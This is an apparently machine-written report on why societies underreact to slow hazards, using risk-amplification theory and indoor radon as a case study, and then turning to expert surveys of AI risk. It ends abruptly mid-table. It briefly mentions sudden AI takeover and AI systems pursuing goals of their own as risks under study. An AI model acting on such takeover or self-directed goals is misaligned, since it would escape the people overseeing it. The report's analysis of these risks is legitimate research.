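# Which AI Risks Society Is Likely to Attenuate Rather Than Amplify

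## What it means for society to attenuate a risk

Social attenuation of risk occurs when people, media and institutions weaken signals about a hazard, so that the response is smaller than the estimated harm would suggest. The opposite process, in which they strengthen those signals and the response is too large for the estimated harm, is called social amplification of risk. Both terms come from risk research, which developed in the 1970s and 1980s around public disputes over nuclear power, chemicals and waste sites. Risks from the same physical agent can be attenuated or amplified. *Risk and Crisis Communication about Invisible Hazards* (Skotnes, Hansen and Krøvel, 2021) cites the geographer Roger Kasperson's observation that people often underrate low-level radiation from natural sources and medical exposures, while concern about radiation from nuclear power plants can far exceed the estimated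 danger.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because the harms that people foresee from AI would arrive in very different ways. A sudden takeover by an AI system would be an acute risk, one that comes as an emergency. Gradual disempowerment would be a chronic risk, one that builds up over years as AI replaces human participation and people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Whether societies will overlook the chronic harms and overreact to the acute ones is an open question. Understanding how a weak response to any hazard comes about helps to answer it.

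### How signals weaken on their way

The standard account, *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), tries to explain why hazards that technical experts rated as minor so often caused a public uproar. Technical analysts usually define risk as probability multiplied by consequences, so they count a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths as equal to one certain death. Most people don't treat the two as equal. They also care whether exposure is voluntary, whether they can influence the outcome, how familiar the hazard is and whether it could become a catastrophe. The radioactivity released in the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors worldwide.

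Kasperson and colleagues borrowed their model from communications theory. A source sends signals to a transmitter, which strengthens some, weakens or drops others, adds a few and sends the new message on. Signals about a risk usually start with a "risk event", something that happens at a particular time and makes a hazard visible, such as an accident, a leak or a published discovery. The transmitters, called "stations", are the people and organizations that receive, alter and pass on information about the risk. They include the scientists who assess the risk, the institutions that manage it, the news media, activist organizations, opinion leaders, public agencies, networks of friends and colleagues, and anyone else who hears the message.

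On this account, a person or body at a station filters the incoming signals, since nobody can attend to more than a fraction of them, and decodes those that get through. They then draw inferences, often by mental shortcut, and judge what the information means for values and policy. They check their interpretation against that of their peers, form an intention to tolerate the risk or to act against it, and then may or may not act. Attenuation can occur at any of these steps. For example, an editor who passes over a report filters the signal out, while a reader who fully understands the report but decides that the danger concerns other people weakens it several steps later.

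Filtering can begin with the scientists. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, which the public was worried about at the time, although it knew that leaded gasoline also released significant amounts of the chemical into the air. The assessment therefore amplified the cancer risks from tainted food and water and attenuated the risk from air, which journalists, politicians and the public heard nothing about from the start.

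People who have no direct experience of a hazard depend on the flow of information, and Kasperson and colleagues single out four of its attributes. Volume matters whether or not the information is accurate, because repeated stories draw attention to one problem and away from others, and remind people of old accidents. Dispute among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatization leaves a memorable image, as headlines about thousands of dead did after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. Symbolic connotations are what people associate with a word or a technology, such as mushroom clouds with nuclear energy or warmth and comfort with solar power.

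The article treats these attributes mainly as amplifiers. A risk is attenuated under roughly the opposite conditions, when it has few stories, no striking image, and pleasant or merely technical associations. Dispute may work in either direction. Kasperson and colleagues expect it to raise concern about risks that the public already fears, but where nobody is afraid yet, an argument among experts may just as well give everyone a reason to wait. Word of mouth does not reliably calm people either. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which Moussaïd and colleagues passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain of people and observed amplification. Because the topic was already controversial, the experiment is weak evidence about hazards that people rarely discuss.

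The information then has to produce a response, and the article proposes four pathways. Individuals use heuristics, or mental shortcuts, and their own values to decide which risks deserve attention. Social and political groups may adopt a risk as a cause, after which rhetoric escalates, new recruits join and views harden. Places and technologies can acquire a stigma, a lasting negative image that makes people avoid them. The fourth pathway is signal value, the extent to which an event suggests that a risk is new, poorly understood or out of control.

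The concept that matters most for slow harms is signal value, the degree to which people take an event as a warning of worse to come. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone thinks they understand trains. Even a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause great alarm, because people do take it as such a warning. A hazard that never produces an event has no signal value.

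When a response does follow, its effects spread from the direct victims to the company or agency responsible, then to the whole industry and sometimes to unrelated technologies. Switzerland once recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it burned. French cheesemakers welcomed their rivals' trouble at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than a quarter. These effects can be wasteful, but they also include lawsuits, higher insurance costs, new monitoring and political pressure, all of which can reduce the hazard. Attenuating a risk prevents the waste, but it also removes this pressure to reduce the hazard.

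Kasperson and colleagues say much less about attenuation itself. Their examples are indoor radon, smoking, driving without seat belts and aflatoxins, the highly carcinogenic mould poisons found in peanut butter. They offer no figures for the public's lack of interest in these hazards, so the examples rest on their judgement. Attenuation cannot simply be ignorance, because scientists had documented all four hazards well and the public still did not respond strongly. Kasperson and colleagues also call attenuation indispensable, since people meet so many risks in a day that they could not cope if they responded fully to each one. Attenuation becomes a problem when it leaves serious harm in place.

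This framework has doubtful predictive power. Its authors said that only time would tell. Zinn and Taylor-Gooby's survey of the field, *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area*, says it "has proved to have weak predictive ability", but gives this verdict in a single sentence without reviewing the tests. However, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, a study of 128 hazard events, found a systematic relation between amplification and the characteristics of the hazards. The 1988 article helps explain the weakness. Direct experience can alarm people, as a flood does, or reassure them, as years of uneventful driving do. Friends can spread a fear or talk it down. Because the framework gives these influences no weights, it can accommodate almost any outcome after the fact. It is more useful for identifying where signals might get lost than for predicting that they will.

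### Hidden hazards

Roger and Jeanne Kasperson took up attenuation directly in a 1991 chapter, *Hidden Hazards*. They asked why some hazards grow without much notice until they have taken a serious toll, and they distinguished five types:

- Global elusive hazards accumulate slowly and across regions, with long time lags and diffuse effects. Political systems that work to short horizons respond to them poorly.
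- Ideological hazards stay hidden because a society's values and assumptions play down the harm or play up the benefits that go with it.
- Marginal hazards fall on people at the edges of a society or economy. Those at the centre rarely see the harm, and the people who suffer it have few means of coping.
- Amplified hazards do much of their damage through secondary effects. Conventional risk assessment leaves these out, so they can grow before anyone intervenes.
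- Value-threatening hazards change institutions, ways of life and basic values. Technology moves faster than institutions can adapt, and disagreement about aims holds up the response.

Despite their name, "amplified" hazards are partly hidden, because an analyst who counts only deaths and injuries will miss the chain of later consequences. One hazard can belong to several types, but the types are useful because they suggest different causes. A hazard may escape attention because of its physical form, who suffers from it, what the observers believe or how the analysts measure. Value-threatening hazards pose an extra difficulty, because a technology that gradually changes what people value also changes the standard by which they would judge the damage. A later generation may sincerely report that it has lost nothing.

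### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists studied how individuals judge risks. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to infer from existing behaviour which risks society will tolerate. According to Zinn and Taylor-Gooby, he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Paul Slovic and colleagues at Decision Research asked people directly instead. In their "psychometric" studies, respondents rated many hazards on scales such as how voluntary the risk was, how well science understood it, and how soon it did harm. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so a statistical technique called factor analysis can reduce them to a few underlying dimensions.

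Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes two main dimensions of how people perceive hazards. Dread combines a perceived lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic calls "unknown risk", applies to hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood by science and slow to cause harm. Dread was more closely related to public attitudes. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths more closely.

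Slow, invisible hazards often don't worry people, even though delay and invisibility both count towards unfamiliarity, which should increase worry. Skotnes and colleagues class radon, mould spores and asbestos as invisible hazards, but also COVID-19, which governments fought by closing down whole countries, and BSE ("mad cow disease"), which set off a food scare. They also report that Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, found that novelty mattered little, and that the severity of the possible consequences and a sense of interfering with nature mattered more. The most likely reading is that invisibility makes a hazard more frightening if people already dread it and easy to forget if they don't.

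### Too weak compared with what?

Calling a response too weak requires a standard to compare it with, and finding one is a central difficulty for the theory. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is any "true" risk that social processes then distort, yet in the same article they describe radon and smoking as significant hazards and warn of "underestimation and underresponse". People cannot underestimate a risk if its size has no value apart from their estimates. Skotnes and colleagues relay the resulting criticism that, in practice, the framework treats the experts' figure as the "real" risk and measures the public against it, which is least defensible where science is uncertain and experts disagree. *Science, Values, & Risk* goes further by treating risk assessment itself as subjective and value-laden.

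People may also have received the signal and decided to accept the risk. A smoker who knows the odds and smokes anyway responds weakly when measured against expected deaths, but no station has failed. Starr's critics complained that he equated the risks people accept with the risks they find acceptable. Inferring attenuation from inaction alone is the opposite mistake, because it treats every accepted risk as a misperceived one.

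The sociologist William Freudenburg questioned the experts' side of the comparison. His *Organizational Management of Long-Term Risks* (1991) reviewed research on risk assessment for a Nevada state agency while the federal government was considering sending the nation's high-level nuclear waste to Nevada. He concluded that official estimates tend to underestimate the risks of technological systems, even when the assessors are honest and competent. Assessors are too confident that they have foreseen every way a system can fail. When a tank of liquefied natural gas ruptured in Cleveland in 1944, 128 people died, largely because no one had realized that the site needed a dike to contain a spill. Assessors also extrapolate from small samples, such as the few shipments of nuclear waste made by 1991. They calculate failure rates for individual pumps and valves, and so miss failures that arise from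 interactions.

Very low risk estimates are especially sensitive to overlooked flaws, an effect Freudenburg calls the statistical power of the hidden flaw. Suppose assessors put the chance of an accident at one in a million per year, but there is a 1 percent chance that they missed a flaw that makes the true figure one in a thousand. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, which is about 11 times the original estimate. A low estimate can also become false because organizations manage a system less carefully when they believe it is safe.

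*Nothing Recedes Like Success* (Freudenburg, 1992) added how institutions decay. People become less vigilant when their job is to watch equipment that nearly always works, and later officials may drop the policies on which an assessment relied. In 1982, for example, Congress required the government to study three possible nuclear waste sites extensively before choosing one. In 1987 it directed the Department of Energy to study only one, in Nevada. Congress then halved the agreed budget of the state's independent study program, and a year later cut what remained by roughly 90 percent.

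Freudenburg acknowledged most of the limits of his argument. He reasoned from published research and accidents, and he conceded that even dramatic examples cannot establish a general pattern. He thought that most assessors try to err on the side of caution. He also left open whether his reasoning extends to dose extrapolation, in which scientists infer the harm of small doses from the known harm of larger ones. Estimates for radon and aflatoxins depend heavily on that method, so his criticism may not apply to these two classic examples of attenuated hazards. It applies best to complex technologies that organizations must run safely for decades.

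We can still judge whether a response is too weak or too strong by comparing it with a benchmark estimate, which is an estimate of harm made independently of the public reaction. It should include its margin of error, but it need not be the final truth. If careful estimates of a death toll differ by a factor of three and hardly anyone acts, the response is too weak by any of them. If experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, we can say only that society is attenuating the risk if the higher estimate is right. If Freudenburg is right about complex technologies, even a response that matches the official estimate may be too weak.

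### Concern, coverage and action

"The response" is also too coarse a term, because it combines concern (what people say worries them), coverage (what the media report), and action (what people and institutions do). Society can attenuate a risk at one of these levels and not at the others.

Concern and coverage often go together. The news media give disproportionate space to rare and dramatic risks, and Kasperson and colleagues cite research by Barbara Combs and Slovic in which people's estimates of the main causes of death correlated with newspaper coverage, though editors may be following their readers as well as leading them. Concern and action are less closely linked. According to Skotnes and colleagues, Sjöberg found that people's demand for measures against a risk depended on how bad the consequences would be and had little to do with how large they thought the risk was. A poll in which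 most respondents see a considerable risk is therefore weak evidence that they want action on it.

A society can act on a risk without protecting people from it. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and starting up are by far the riskiest phases of operation. To show that a society has responded adequately, one must show that the harm went down, or at least that the measures could plausibly reduce it.

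### Eight attenuation features

Hazards that draw too little response often share certain traits. The eight below are this report's synthesis of research on risk perception, and no published study has tested them as a set. Each makes a weak response more likely but does not guarantee it.

1. No datable event. The harm builds up without an accident, leak or discovery to report. Policies tend to follow the most recent and dramatic incidents and to miss slow onset, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Updating Mental Models of Risk* points out. Olson (2016), in *Missing the Slow Train*, gives an example of how harmless a slow rate can look: the climate warmed by an average of 0.13 degrees Celsius per decade over fifty years, while projections for the end of the century run as high as 4.8 degrees.

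2. No identifiable victim. Statistics may show that an illness has become more common without showing which patients would otherwise have stayed well. Zinn and Taylor-Gooby note that estimates of this kind hold for groups and do not strictly apply to individual cases, which leaves a journalist with no one to interview.

3. No one clearly to blame. Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating structural models into research on the social amplification of risk*, found that public response appears to depend on two perceptions: that incompetent management caused the event, and that it is a sign of future risk. Harm that results from millions of ordinary choices offers no manager to accuse.

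4. Low dread. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, attributes the greatest potential for ripple effects to events that people dread or understand poorly, and adds that distrust of institutions amplifies risk. A mild-seeming hazard from a trusted source has neither push behind it.

5. Benefits to those exposed. People judge partly by feeling, and a product they enjoy or rely on brings good feelings to mind before any thought of harm. They are also more tolerant of risks that they have chosen.

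6. Long delay. People find it hard to connect an invisible cause with an effect that appears years later, and they discount future harm even when they understand it well. Delay is the most ambiguous feature on the list, because in Slovic's studies it also made a hazard seem less familiar.

7. No organized group raising the alarm. Activist organizations are among the stations in the 1988 framework, and political conflict is one of its routes to public attention. A hazard with no campaigners, professional body or organized victims lacks both.

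8. No measured baseline. If nobody recorded the earlier state of affairs, nobody can prove a decline. Poor measurement also holds back regulation: Skotnes and colleagues describe indoor mould, for which researchers have not firmly established how much exposure does how much harm, and for which official guidelines are consequently sparse.

These features affect one another. A long delay makes it harder to assign blame, and without a baseline there is seldom a discovery to announce, so simply counting the features would count the same weakness more than once. One strong influence in the other direction, such as high dread or an effective campaign, may outweigh several of them. The features can also change quickly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) uses COVID-19 to introduce the "creeping crisis", a threat whose potential for disruption people do not fully understand.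 Within months of the first reported cases, COVID-19 had daily death counts, named victims and the attention of governments worldwide.

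## Indoor radon and other slow hazards that drew little reaction

Radon is a radioactive gas that forms as uranium in rock and soil decays. It seeps into houses through cracks in the foundations and collects indoors. People can't see or smell it, but breathing it for years raises their risk of lung cancer. American researchers began studying public reactions to radon in the mid-1980s. Their work is unusually good evidence about attenuation because it includes field experiments on how to overcome it.

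### Radon in American homes

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, making it the second leading cause of lung cancer after smoking. EPA's *Health Risk of Radon* gives an uncertainty range of 8,000 to 45,000 deaths. Scientists first estimated the risk from studies of underground miners, and some researchers doubted that the results applied to houses. In 2005 two teams pooled earlier studies of residents, one in North America and one in Europe, and both found the link to lung cancer that the mining data had predicted. The estimate is therefore better supported now than in 1988, when Kasperson and colleagues chose radon as an example.

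Most people who die from radon are current or former smokers. Of the 21,000 deaths a year that EPA attributes to radon, only about 2,900 are among people who never smoked. The agency advises repairs at 4 picocuries of radon per litre of air. Of 1,000 smokers exposed to that level all their lives, about 62 could get lung cancer, compared with about 7 of 1,000 people who have never smoked. A smoker might reasonably conclude that quitting matters more than fixing the basement. EPA's *What about the NPR Story on Radon?*, a reply to a radio report, answers that radon contributes to all 21,000 deaths and also exposes family members who never chose the risk.

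EPA attributes about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year to secondhand smoke, almost the same as the estimated number from radon among people who never smoked. Secondhand smoke also causes asthma attacks and other illness, so its total harm is larger. Still, lawmakers across much of the country have banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants, while testing a private house for radon remains mostly voluntary.

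Healio's *Survey* (2024) describes a poll of 1,006 people in which 75 percent said they had not had their home tested for radon, 55 percent were not concerned about exposure and 48 percent did not know about the risk. Indifference doesn't fully explain the lack of testing. Since 45 percent did not say they were unconcerned and at most 25 percent had tested, at least 20 percent had neither tested nor said they were unconcerned.

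People have responded to radon, but weakly for a hazard that kills 8,000 people a year by even the lowest estimate. Owners have tested tens of millions of homes and fixed about two million with high levels, according to EPA. About seven million high-radon homes remain, according to the agency's *Prevent Lung Cancer*, so owners have fixed roughly two in nine after more than thirty years of official warnings. Michael Repacholi of the World Health Organization called radon "an easily reducible health risk".

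### A hazard without a villain

Radon did once have a dramatic risk event. In 1984 the engineer Stanley Watras set off the radiation alarm as he left work at the Limerick nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Safety officials found no leak at the plant and no other contaminated workers, so they took readings at Watras's house. His family was living over a crack in the earth's crust that acted as a natural chimney for radon. Abate, in *Radon Research Typifies Challenges Facing Risk Assessment*, credits this discovery with starting a national alarm.

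The alarm left most people unmoved, even in neighboring New Jersey. In *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon*, Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz (1987) found that apathy was the most common response. They drew on a 1986 survey of 800 state residents and on questionnaires from 141 people who were potentially at risk or had already reacted to information about radon. One striking event is evidently not enough to keep people worried about a hazard that produces no further events.

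Peter Sandman, who headed a research program on environmental communication at Rutgers University, explained the apathy by separating hazard from outrage. Hazard is what experts measure, roughly the number of people who will die. Sandman uses "outrage" for everything else that makes a risk upsetting, including the dread and unfamiliarity that Slovic measured, but he focuses more on who caused the risk and how they respond to complaints. In his view, the public responds to both hazard and outrage. People feel more outrage when a risk comes from industry rather than nature, when it seems immoral, and when the people in charge seem untrustworthy or don't listen.

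People have nobody to blame for natural radon. "Geological radon has no villain," Sandman said in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy*. "It's God's radon." People are also exposed to it at home, where they are used to feeling safe.

Sandman added that radon from landfill was a very different problem, and New Jersey had a case of that too. In the 1920s the US Radium Company ran a factory in Essex County where workers painted clock dials with radium. Weir's *E Pluribus Unum* recounts how its waste got into soil that builders later used to fill in ground and make cement for foundations. When state officials found dangerous amounts of radon in the houses there, politicians reacted quickly, while other residents of the state were ignoring the same gas in their basements. A state senate committee held a hearing in the West Orange town hall in December 1983,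 and the transcript, New Jersey Senate's *Recent Findings of Radium and Radon Gas Contamination in Homes* (1983), lists a member of Congress among those present. The EPA later carried out one of the most complicated cleanups in its history.

This comparison supports Sandman, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The radium waste gave off gamma radiation, indoors and out, as well as radon, and it lay within 130 acres, where neighbours could easily organize. Money may matter as much as anger. Residents on contaminated landfill could hope that a company or the government would pay, whereas an owner who finds natural radon has to pay for the repair and may have to tell the next buyer about it, which is a good reason not to test. People also dread both cancer and radiation, so by Sandman's list they should have been more upset about radon than they were.

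### What got people to test

People can come to accept that their homes might have high radon levels without becoming more likely to test for it. In *Perceived susceptibility and self-protective behavior*, Weinstein, Sandman and Roberts (1991) report an experiment with 647 people. They telephoned one group to say that they lived in a high-risk area and followed up with a personal letter. This group became more likely than a minimally treated group to accept that their homes might have high levels, but no more likely to order a test. Across the sample, people who felt more at risk did order more tests, so a survey alone would have suggested that raising perceived risk would increase testing.

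The psychologist Neil Weinstein had developed a model that makes sense of this result. *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1992) distinguishes seven states: being unaware of an issue, being aware but not engaged, deciding what to do, having decided against acting, planning to act, acting, and keeping up the precaution. The obstacles to action differ between states. Someone who has never thought about radon may need a reason to care, but another warning is of little use to someone who already plans to test and hasn't yet done it.

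Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998) tested that prediction in a larger experiment on homeowners in Columbus, Ohio, reported in *Experimental evidence for stages of health behavior change*. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Examples*, all the homeowners first watched an informational video, and the researchers then selected those who were undecided and those who had decided to test but had not ordered a kit. They compared a message about the high risk in local homes with practical guidance that made testing easy. Among people who had already decided to test, about a third of those who received the guidance ordered a kit, compared with about a tenth of those who received only the risk message, which was hardly better than the control group. The risk message moved undecided people closer to a decision, but few of them ordered a kit. Across the randomized trials of radon messages,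 ordering rates among people who had not already decided to test have stayed below 20 percent.

People who find high radon levels in their homes do not always fix the problem. *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989) examined New Jersey residents who had tested and found more than 4 picocuries per litre. In a later introduction to the article, Sandman writes that such people were hard to persuade and that information alone was not enough, but that the findings may apply better to new issues than to radon, which is now familiar.

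Adding radon tests to something people already do, such as buying a house, has probably achieved more than alarming them. In 1993 EPA urged house buyers to make sellers test for radon before completing a sale, just as they did for termites. The *New York Times* report of this advice appears in Atomic Insights' *Bill Sacks*, a post on a nuclear energy blog that accuses the agency of spreading fear about low levels of radiation. EPA says a radon test is now a standard part of a sale in many states. A sale sets a deadline and brings an inspector into the house, and the buyer gains from finding a fault that the seller may have to pay for. The evidence is circumstantial, since publicity continued over the same decades and nobody assigned sales at random.

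Building rules require even less effort from householders. A builder can lay gravel and plastic sheeting under a new house and run a vent pipe from there to the roof, which keeps much of the gas out of the rooms. Where a code requires this, it protects even families who have never heard of radon. In 1993 EPA was also urging such measures for new houses. But they don't help people in existing houses, and a test at sale doesn't help people who rent or never move.

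States have acted unevenly on radon, even to protect children. The Center for Health Journalism's *In radon's ground zero, leaders have failed to protect Ohioans* reports, citing the Environmental Law Institute, that 11 states require radon tests in schools and at least 13 require them in child care centres. Ohio requires neither, and it refused a request for $15 million to help schools test. A year earlier, its legislators had approved $432,652 to remove radon, asbestos and other toxic substances from state buildings where they work.

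### Why wide exposure can raise concern

Radon suggests that a hazard with no culprit and few visible events will draw a weak response, but a single hazard can't show how general the pattern is. In 1992, Ortwin Renn, a co-author of the 1988 framework, and four colleagues analysed 128 hazard events in the United States to look for general patterns. Experts rated the physical harm, including casualties and the number of people exposed. The researchers counted news stories to measure coverage, and students rated how they perceived the events. Delphi panels judged the wider consequences for society. In these panels, experts give separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own.

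The extent of exposure correlated with the other variables at about 0.25 to 0.48, while casualties mostly correlated weakly with them. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so exposure shared about 6 to 23 percent of its variation with each of the other measures. These relationships are modest, but it is surprising that they were generally stronger than those for casualties. People seem to react more to how many of them a hazard may have exposed than to how many it killed. One plausible reason is that an event that exposes a whole town leaves thousands of people wondering about their own health, even if it kills nobody.

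Renn and colleagues then fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how strongly each variable affects the next in an order the researchers choose. Their order runs from physical harm through news coverage and perception to public response, and then to economic and political effects. The results fit the framework's central idea that physical harm affects society largely through these intermediate steps, but they cannot prove the order because the data are correlational. The Delphi experts had also lived through the news coverage, which may have influenced their judgement of how serious the consequences were. Students do not represent the public well, and a count of stories does not distinguish reassuring reports from frightening ones.

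This study is evidence that people don't always ignore diffuse harms. If wide exposure tends to raise concern, a harm that reaches almost everyone may draw more attention than one that seriously injures a few. Widely used AI systems could therefore draw concern even if they harm each user only slightly.

However, the sample contained only hazards that had already produced a reported event. Researchers cannot count news stories about an event that never happened, or ask students how they felt about it. Practically every American breathes some radon indoors, at an average of about 1.3 picocuries per litre, yet the reaction has been weak. If Renn and colleagues had been able to add many hazards like this, with very wide exposure and no event, the correlation between exposure and concern would have been lower and might have disappeared. Their findings therefore apply to what happens after a hazard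 has made the news, and leave open whether a hazard without events ever makes the news.

### Passing a warning from person to person

People might still hear by word of mouth about a hazard that journalists neglect. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested how messages about a dreaded and a less dreaded topic change as they pass from person to person. They arranged 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, in 14 chains. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, the dreaded topic, and seven with food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that together were balanced, then wrote a message to the next person, who read only that message and wrote a new one. At the sixth position each chain split into two branches, and in one of them the sixth person also received the original articles.

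Participants were more concerned about nuclear energy than about food additives, as the researchers had intended. In messages about nuclear energy, 74 percent of statements were negative, compared with 65 percent in messages about food additives. Messages became significantly more negative as they passed along the nuclear energy chains, but not along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that messages about dreaded topics turn negative faster.

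Their own statistics do not support that conclusion well. A significant trend in one group and none in another does not show that the trends differ, because both may be close to the significance threshold. The proper test is whether the effect of position in the chain depends on the topic, and that interaction was far from significant (p = 0.622). Participants' ratings of the danger also rose by about the same amount in both conditions, an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It does show that discussing a mild-seeming risk does not always calm people, since food additives seemed more dangerous to participants after the exchange.

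Returning the balanced articles to the chain reduced distortion but left the messages about as negative. People distorted 20 percent of statements in the branch that received the articles and 61 percent in the other. People who already knew something about the topic changed their minds less when they received a negative message.

For a hazard like radon, the experiment's main limitation is that every participant had to write a message. In ordinary life, most people who hear about radon never mention it to anyone. If dull risks disappear mainly because nobody passes them on, requiring everyone in the chain to do so removes the process that would attenuate them. We can learn from the experiment how a risk changes in conversation, but not which risks people bother to discuss.

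### Creeping crises

Political scientists have studied the same problem in how governments respond to threats. Boin and colleagues describe a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems. It develops over time and across places, smaller events foreshadow it, and the authorities do too little about it even though some people are paying attention. The researchers track how far the threat has developed separately from how much attention it receives, and the danger lies in the gap between the two.

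Treating symptoms can widen this gap. When officials handle an early outbreak well, public attention moves on while the cause continues to grow. Overuse of antibiotics, one of the article's examples, breeds resistant bacteria over many years, and the harm appears as separate infections in separate hospitals. A hospital can handle its own outbreak well without addressing the overuse. A series of small successes may hide a worsening problem, which makes incident counts a poor guide to slow hazards.

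People often overlook available information about a hazard until a single named victim draws attention to it. In the 1980s American politicians avoided speaking about AIDS for years while it killed gay men, drug users and members of minorities. The Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had warned for years about organized crime before a gunman killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019. Politicians professed shock the next day and called for a comprehensive response.

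Boin and colleagues doubt that a problem's traits explain much about the attention it gets. They note that people can worry about things for which there is no evidence, such as UFOs, and disregard threats for which there is ample data. They put more weight on politics, including how campaigners push a particular description of a problem and how officials guard the existing agenda. If they are right, a list of attenuation features will have limited predictive power. Renn and colleagues did find that exposure was related to the reaction, so traits matter to some extent, but the correlations were below 0.5, so politics and luck could still matter a great deal.

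One weakness of the creeping crisis concept as an explanation is that its definition includes an inadequate response, so a slow threat that the authorities handle well does not qualify, and the known cases will all be failures. Boin and colleagues offer the concept as the start of a research program and list questions rather than results. They also require precursor events, but some slow hazards, such as soil erosion, produce hardly any. Olson and Rejeski (2018), in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy*, cite an estimate by the ecologist David Pimentel that the world has lost half its topsoil in 150 years. Pimentel replied "who gets excited about dirt?" when asked why this was not a matter of great concern.

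Olson and Rejeski blame the neglect of such threats partly on editors, who look for conflict, novelty and sudden loss, and partly on government, where American political appointees stay two years on average. They also argue that human brains evolved to respond to sudden and intentional threats. That may be true, but slowness makes attention harder to win without ruling it out. Climate change is slow, complicated and unintended, and it has still produced treaties, mass protests and constant news coverage, even if the measures taken so far fall short.

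### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Olson and Rejeski misdescribe a study they cite to support their case. They write that the European Environment Agency looked back at 88 slow-moving environmental problems and found clear policy failure in 84 of them. The 88 cases come from *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the agency's 2013 report on early warnings. Hansen and Tickner collected cases that other writers had called overreactions, to find out how many really were.

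A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent on the scale used), that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
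| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The figure of 84 evidently comes from subtracting the four false positives. Those 84 cases are not policy failures, and many are neither slow nor environmental, such as breast implants, Chemical Mace and a possible link between fizzy drinks and cancer. Some of the real risks, such as the destruction of the ozone layer, are well known because governments acted on them.

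BusinessGreen's press summary, *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'*, stretched the result in another direction by reporting that scientists' early alarms about new technologies are rarely false. Hansen and Tickner sampled accusations of overreaction rather than early alarms, and most of these accusations came from a handful of books and reports by critics of regulation. Their definition of a regulatory false positive also excludes any alarm that regulators ignored. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, but it does not count because no authority restricted the vaccine. Of the 32 cases they settled as either a real risk or a regulatory false positive, 4 (one in eight) were false positives, which is a low rate but well above 4 in 88.

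Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are few compared with false negatives, the real risks on which nobody acted in time. Their chapter has no comparable count of false negatives, so it cannot establish this. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The review does support the narrower point that an accusation of overreaction is weak evidence that a risk is small.

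The four false positives show that overreaction does harm too. In 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. The vaccine cost $135 million. About 40 million people got it, some died as an unintended result, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what officials knew at the time.

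Hansen and Tickner classed radon in houses, number 64 on the list, as a real risk, although a critic had cited it as a false alarm. Evidently, people can complain that officials are exaggerating a danger even when the public mostly ignores it.

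## Where expert ratings of AI risks and public worry differ

Researchers can estimate how many people radon kills because they have decades of data on miners and householders. They have no comparable data for most AI risks, either because the harm hasn't happened yet or because nobody has agreed how to count it. So to judge whether people worry too little about an AI risk, we have to compare what they say with what experts say. Expert opinion is a less reliable benchmark than a count of lung cancers, but it is still useful if we look closely at the question the experts answered.

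### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, as Renn and his colleagues had, and showed panellists each other's anonymous reasons as well as the ratings. Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 panellists completed all three.

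The 24 risks come from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose curators sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The 24 range from discrimination, scams and toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, a panellist divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. The researchers defined the levels in ten areas of harm, including these three:

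| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
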